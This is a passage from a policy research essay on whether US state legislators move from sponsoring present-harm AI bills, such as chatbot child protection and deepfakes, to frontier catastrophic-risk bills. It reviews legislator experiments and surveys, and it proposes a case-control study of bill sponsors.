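Five of the seven co-sponsors of SB 3261, which included the child-protection plan, also signed SB 315, which did not. Seven of the ten from SB 3312 did the same, so the first group was no more likely to drop out. Rezin, who had her own bill on chatbots and minors, signed SB 3261 and in May became the first Republican on SB 315. Child protection may have drawn her in, but she stayed without it. Most of the other returning co-sponsors signed SB 315 only after the Senate had passed it, when signing carried no risk, as did seven of the eight Republican senators who eventually joined. This suggests that child protection matters most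 early on, before anyone knows whether a bill will pass.

Nebraska is the main evidence for the second possibility. The committee there replaced all of Storer's mixed bill with rules for chatbots, which addressed the familiar harm but not catastrophic risk. Illinois legislators started from a similar mixed text but kept the rules on catastrophic risk and left self-harm to a separate bill, SB 316. Having a separate bill can't fully explain the difference, because Nebraska's committee had other chatbot bills too. Illinois also had a text limited to catastrophic risk ready to use and, by May, the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

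Testimony on mixed bills can draw attention to frontier risks or away from them. At the April hearing in Illinois, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project began with at least seven families who had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide, then turned to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Listeners might have concluded that companies that fail to protect teenagers can't be trusted with more dangerous abilities, or they might equally have remembered only the suicides.

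Hearing transcripts would help show whether child protection mainly widens support for a bill or mainly distracts from its rules on catastrophe. A researcher could count the committee's questions on each subject, then compare hearings on pure and mixed bills before the same legislators. Successive amendments would also help. If child protection mainly widens support, negotiators would likely drop it once they have the votes and keep the rules on catastrophe, as they did in Illinois. If it mainly distracts, they would likely drop the rules on catastrophe first, and do so more often in mixed bills than in pure ones. Dated drafts would show whether a sponsor began with child protection or added it after a pure bill failed to find support. So far only the Illinois and Nebraska bills have gone through a full round of rewriting, with opposite results.

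## Surveys and experiments with legislators

Bills, votes and hearing records show what lawmakers did, but not what they would have done with a different history. Experiments offer better evidence of that, because researchers can give randomly chosen officials different information and compare what they do next. Several such studies involve elected officials, and a few are about AI. They suggest that in 2021 most state legislators had no fixed idea of what kind of problem AI was, and that politicians in general find it hard to drop a policy once they have invested in it. None of these studies is about frontier bills or follows the same lawmakers over time.

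### An email to every state legislator

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment by two political scientists at Purdue University. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. Each legislator was randomly sent one of six versions. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. All the emails included an invitation to a webinar. The researchers counted who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

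Emails with stories raised engagement by 30 percent relative to the control email, and emails with expert information did about as well. If 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, for example, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. In both parties, emails about social and ethical effects worked as well as emails about economics and geopolitics.

The arrest of Robert Williams is a present harm, so the result makes it plausible that a single victim's story can draw a legislator into AI policy. We don't know whether a story about an engineered pandemic would do the same, because the emails dealt with social and economic effects, not catastrophic risk. The lack of difference between the two frames suggests that few legislators had settled on one view of AI by 2021, so if they are anchored now, it happened later.

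Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to engage. This could mean that experience with AI legislation makes lawmakers less curious, which would support anchoring, but the finding compares states rather than individual legislators. Many members of a legislature with an AI law had nothing to do with writing it, and those who did write it probably had better sources than an unsolicited email. Schiff and Schiff also found much more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so some of the clicks may have come from aides.

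Anyone with the original mailing list could now check which recipients went on to sponsor AI bills. A single email is almost certainly too weak to redirect a career, so the check would probably find no difference between the experiment's groups. But it would take little work, and those groups were assigned at random, unlike the groups in any comparison of sponsors' records.

### What legislators said, and how they voted

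For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff used the same mailing list to survey legislative offices. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, about 2 percent of those invited, and none was in California. Of these, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI at once, and 73 percent thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern. Privacy legislation was the most popular proposal, with 64 percent in favour. The second most popular, at 45 percent, was requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and support for it did not differ significantly between the parties.

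Frontier bills also include risk assessments, but the question didn't mention advanced models or catastrophe, and the survey took place about a year before ChatGPT came out. With 129 replies, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 9 points. People who answer a survey on AI also tend to be more interested in AI than their colleagues are.

The researchers asked respondents whether they had proposed or sponsored AI legislation, but they did not compare sponsors with everyone else. The sample probably had too few sponsors for a useful comparison. State legislatures considered roughly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Even if each bill had a different sponsor, that is 2 percent of all state legislators, or about three people in a random sample of 129.

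The article's case studies of four early AI laws are more useful. In 2021 Colorado's legislators split along party lines over a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. A year later they passed limits on facial recognition with support from both parties, including from some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill. So opposing one AI bill didn't stop these lawmakers from supporting another. In Idaho, legislators who had opposed a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial became more interested after a witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. They applied a lesson from health care to criminal justice, which is a small example of the transfer that the learning explanation requires.

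Progress was narrower in Illinois, where legislators made the rules on AI in hiring stricter but did not extend them to other subjects. In 2019 they required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. In 2021 they also required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, which one supporter described as "dipping our toe in the water".

The Idaho bill was also an early case of an outside group helping to write legislation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting it. Its members lose business when courts release defendants on the advice of software instead of requiring bail. When arguments about racial bias met resistance, the bill's supporters switched to arguing for transparency, and it passed unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue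 to whichever policy area is politically easiest. If sponsors choose their framing this way, presenting a frontier bill as child protection is better evidence of which votes are available than of how its sponsor sees AI.

All four cases are laws that passed, and the evidence concerns votes and arguments, which reveal less about a lawmaker's interests than sponsorship does.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

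Opinions can also change quickly among officials who have done no work on AI. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials before and after ChatGPT came out, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
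| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The two surveys used separate samples, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds, and Hatz and colleagues do not rule out causes other than ChatGPT. But an 18-point rise is far too large to be sampling error. Most of these officials had no AI bill to learn from, since 57 percent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

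A sponsor's career doesn't show on its own whether working on an early AI bill changed their views. A state senator who introduced a deepfake bill in 2022 and was more worried about AI a year later might have become just as worried without the bill. Finding out would require comparing that senator with similar colleagues who didn't introduce one, over the same months.

The officials' policy preferences were mostly about familiar harms. Stricter data privacy rules had 80 percent support, and audits of hiring software for bias had 52 percent. Rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" had 72 percent support, but that wording combines concerns that present-harm bills and frontier bills treat separately. More than half of the officials also saw a larger danger, expecting AI to make a war between great powers more likely, although about a quarter said they didn't know.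 Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they could still be influenced by what they learn or by anyone who brings them a finished bill.

### When politicians resist new information

Officials who know little about a policy do not necessarily want to learn more. Butler, Volden, Dynes and Shor (2017) ran two experiments inside national surveys of US municipal officials. They described another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures and offered each official a chance to find out more. Officials ideologically predisposed against the policy were less willing to learn about it. Stressing that the policy had worked, or that members of the official's own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance.

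If state legislators react the same way, a Republican who sponsors deepfake bills might ignore a frontier law from California but read one from Utah. Contacts made through present-harm bills would then help only when they included someone from the legislator's own party. But the experiment measured interest in reading about a zoning policy that another city already had, and zoning has little in common with catastrophic AI risk.

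Research on bias among politicians supports anchoring better than the wheel-of-fortune experiment does. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared them with non-politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of choice. They were more inclined to keep investing in a failing course because of what they had already put into it, and to stick with whichever policy the task presented as the status quo.

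A lawmaker with those habits would keep repairing a discrimination law long after a newcomer would have moved on. Robert Rodriguez's years of work on Colorado's AI Act could be an example, but an outsider can't easily tell this bias from good judgment, because a sponsor who abandons a half-finished law may lose it altogether. The same bias would also lead a sponsor of frontier AI bills to keep going after a defeat, as Scott Wiener did after the veto of SB 1047. So it would make lawmakers slow to leave any subject they had taken up, including frontier AI.

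Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) came closer to ordinary legislative work by using field experiments to measure how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussions affect legislators' positions on proposals. The method would suit AI bills well. Staff could brief a randomly chosen half of a technology committee on a pending frontier AI bill, and researchers could compare how many members of each half later co-sponsored it. Co-sponsoring a bill is much easier than sponsoring one, but it is publicly recorded with a date.

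Outside groups might also supply such briefings. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting* (2019) found that legislators are especially receptive to policy entrepreneurs who bring them new and reliable information. A group that brings a lawmaker a bill may also teach the lawmaker about the issue, so outside supply and learning are hard to separate. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* suggests a way to study learning from colleagues instead. It linked legislators in different states who had signed the same environmental policy statements, then used a field experiment to test whether support for a policy spreads along those links. The 62 lawmakers who signed the AI working group's letter in 2024 would provide a similar network.

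### Whether one worry crowds out another

Anchoring assumes that attention to one kind of harm leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the reverse direction on the public, examining whether attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms. In online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants worried more about the immediate harms throughout.

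The result weakens the general idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It doesn't test anchoring, in which lawmakers start with immediate harms and lose sight of catastrophe. The study tested the reverse, whether news about catastrophe reduces concern about immediate harms, and its participants were members of the public who read a few headlines. They already cared most about immediate harms, so a story about catastrophe had little chance of displacing that concern. Concern about catastrophe starts lower and may be easier to displace.

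The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes on the finding, gives the sample as 10,800 people, and extends the point to worries about AI in general. That may be true of worry, but sponsoring a bill takes time, and some legislatures limit how many bills each member can introduce, as Colorado does with its limit of five. A senator who is equally worried about deepfakes and pandemics may therefore be able to sponsor a bill on only one of them.

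Advocates have their own reason to begin with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. If legislators respond as the public does, groups that want frontier laws will keep opening with chatbots' effects on teenagers, and many sponsors of those laws will seem to have come to the subject through present harms even if they did not.

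### Research on the bills themselves

Political scientists have also studied large numbers of state AI bills, but mainly through votes. In *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi and colleagues found that Democrats and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support consumer protection requirements for AI, and that states with rising unemployment and inflation made less AI policy. According to the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Making AI policy*, Parinandi also finds that partisan alignments and state institutional capacity shape where and how consumer protection and economic development policies appear. These findings cover support for bills and differences between states, but not what sponsors went on to do.

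Democrats also sponsored all three enacted frontier laws, so party could distort a simple count of sponsors, just as an interest in technology could. A fair comparison has to be between members of the same party.

### Why a click differs from a career

A legislator can answer an email in a few seconds, and nobody will hold the answer against them. Work on a bill lasts months or years and involves hearings, angry lobbyists, failed drafts, and colleagues who remember how the sponsor behaved. It is hard to say in general whether short experiments make lawmakers look more or less open to new subjects than they are.

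Learning probably builds up slowly, so an experiment based on one email would underestimate it. Legislators learn very little from a single fact sheet but might learn a great deal from two years of negotiating with technology companies. Anchoring should also take time, because lawmakers have to work on a subject before it becomes hard to leave, and in 2021 most had done no work on AI. Their equal interest in ethical and economic messages is therefore compatible with strong anchoring later among the few who went on to write AI laws. An experiment on lawmakers who already had AI bills would be more informative, but until recently there were too few of them.

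Another weakness of surveys is that respondents can agree with every item on a list without giving anything up. A legislator can tick both "privacy" and "risk assessments" on a survey, but has to choose between them when deciding which bills to sponsor.

### A study that researchers could carry out now

The bills are public, and a small team could classify a few thousand of them, using a language model for the first sort. The team would list every state AI bill introduced from 2019 on, with its lead sponsor and date. Two people who could not see the sponsor's name would then label each bill as present-harm, frontier, both or neither. They would also mark whether each present-harm bill regulates AI developers or punishes people who misuse AI, because sponsors should learn more from the first kind that they can apply to frontier bills.

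The rules for counting bills should be set in advance. When legislators replace a bill's whole text, the new text should get its own date and code. Otherwise SB 315 would wrongly count as a frontier bill from January 2025. Companion bills in the two chambers should count as one bill with two sponsors.

Frontier sponsors are so rare that a random sample of legislators would contain almost none. Researchers could instead run a case-control study, a design often used for rare diseases, which starts with the patients and compares them with similar healthy people. The cases would be all lawmakers who have introduced a frontier bill, including those whose bills died. For each one, researchers would find ten colleagues who were in office at the time and had not introduced such a bill, matched on party, committee, profession and earlier interest in technology, and from the same state where possible.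 They would then compare what share of each group had already sponsored a present-harm bill.

The team should not match on anything that came after a lawmaker's first AI bill. A seat on a technology committee, for example, might be a reward for work on deepfakes, in which case matching on it would hide part of the effect. Official biographies list lawmakers' professions. These matter because legislators with scientific training often act as trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues, according to a research plan from Rutgers (2024). Reports from state AI committees could help show what members had already studied. *Regulating AI* (2026) analyses 18 of these reports as documents but does not trace what individual members did next.

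Mary Edly-Allen would be fairly easy to match, since other former educators in state senates write bills on violence against women. Alex Bores would be very hard to match, because few legislators have a master's degree in computer science and years at a data company. Dropping him would make the remaining matches closer but leave out one of the most important sponsors.

About eleven states had bills on frontier or general-purpose models in March 2026, often with a sponsor in each chamber, so the team might find 25 frontier sponsors. The table assumes that 30 percent of the comparison lawmakers had an earlier present-harm bill. It shows how far the percentage among frontier sponsors would have to be from 30 for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold.

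| Frontier sponsors | Comparison lawmakers | To detect learning, share with an earlier present-harm bill must reach | To detect anchoring, it must fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | about 58% | about 7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 44% | about 17% |

With 25 sponsors, only a very strong effect would show up. Anchoring would be especially hard to detect, because no more than about two of the 25 could have an earlier present-harm bill. Sponsors who work in pairs or copy the same template are not independent cases, which makes any effect somewhat harder to detect than the count of 25 suggests.

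Even a clear difference could come from an interest in technology that the matching missed. The team could check whether present-harm bills also predict later bills on drones or cryptocurrency. If they predict those just as strongly, they are probably a sign of general enthusiasm for technology. To look for signs that outside groups supplied the frontier bills, the team could measure how closely each bill's text follows an earlier one, and compare the bill's date with the dates when lobbyists registered. It could also ask advocacy groups, in confidence, which lawmakers had turned them down.

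Surveying the same legislators every year could help show whether sponsoring a first AI bill changes their views on catastrophic risk, which bills alone can't show. Researchers could contact every legislator who files a first AI bill in the 2027 sessions, along with a matched colleague who files none. The plan would fail with a response rate of 2 percent, so they would need help from an organisation that lawmakers already trust, such as the National Conference of State Legislatures. They would also have to conduct the first survey before the bill's first hearing, when the sponsor is unlikely to have learned much from the bill or become invested in it.
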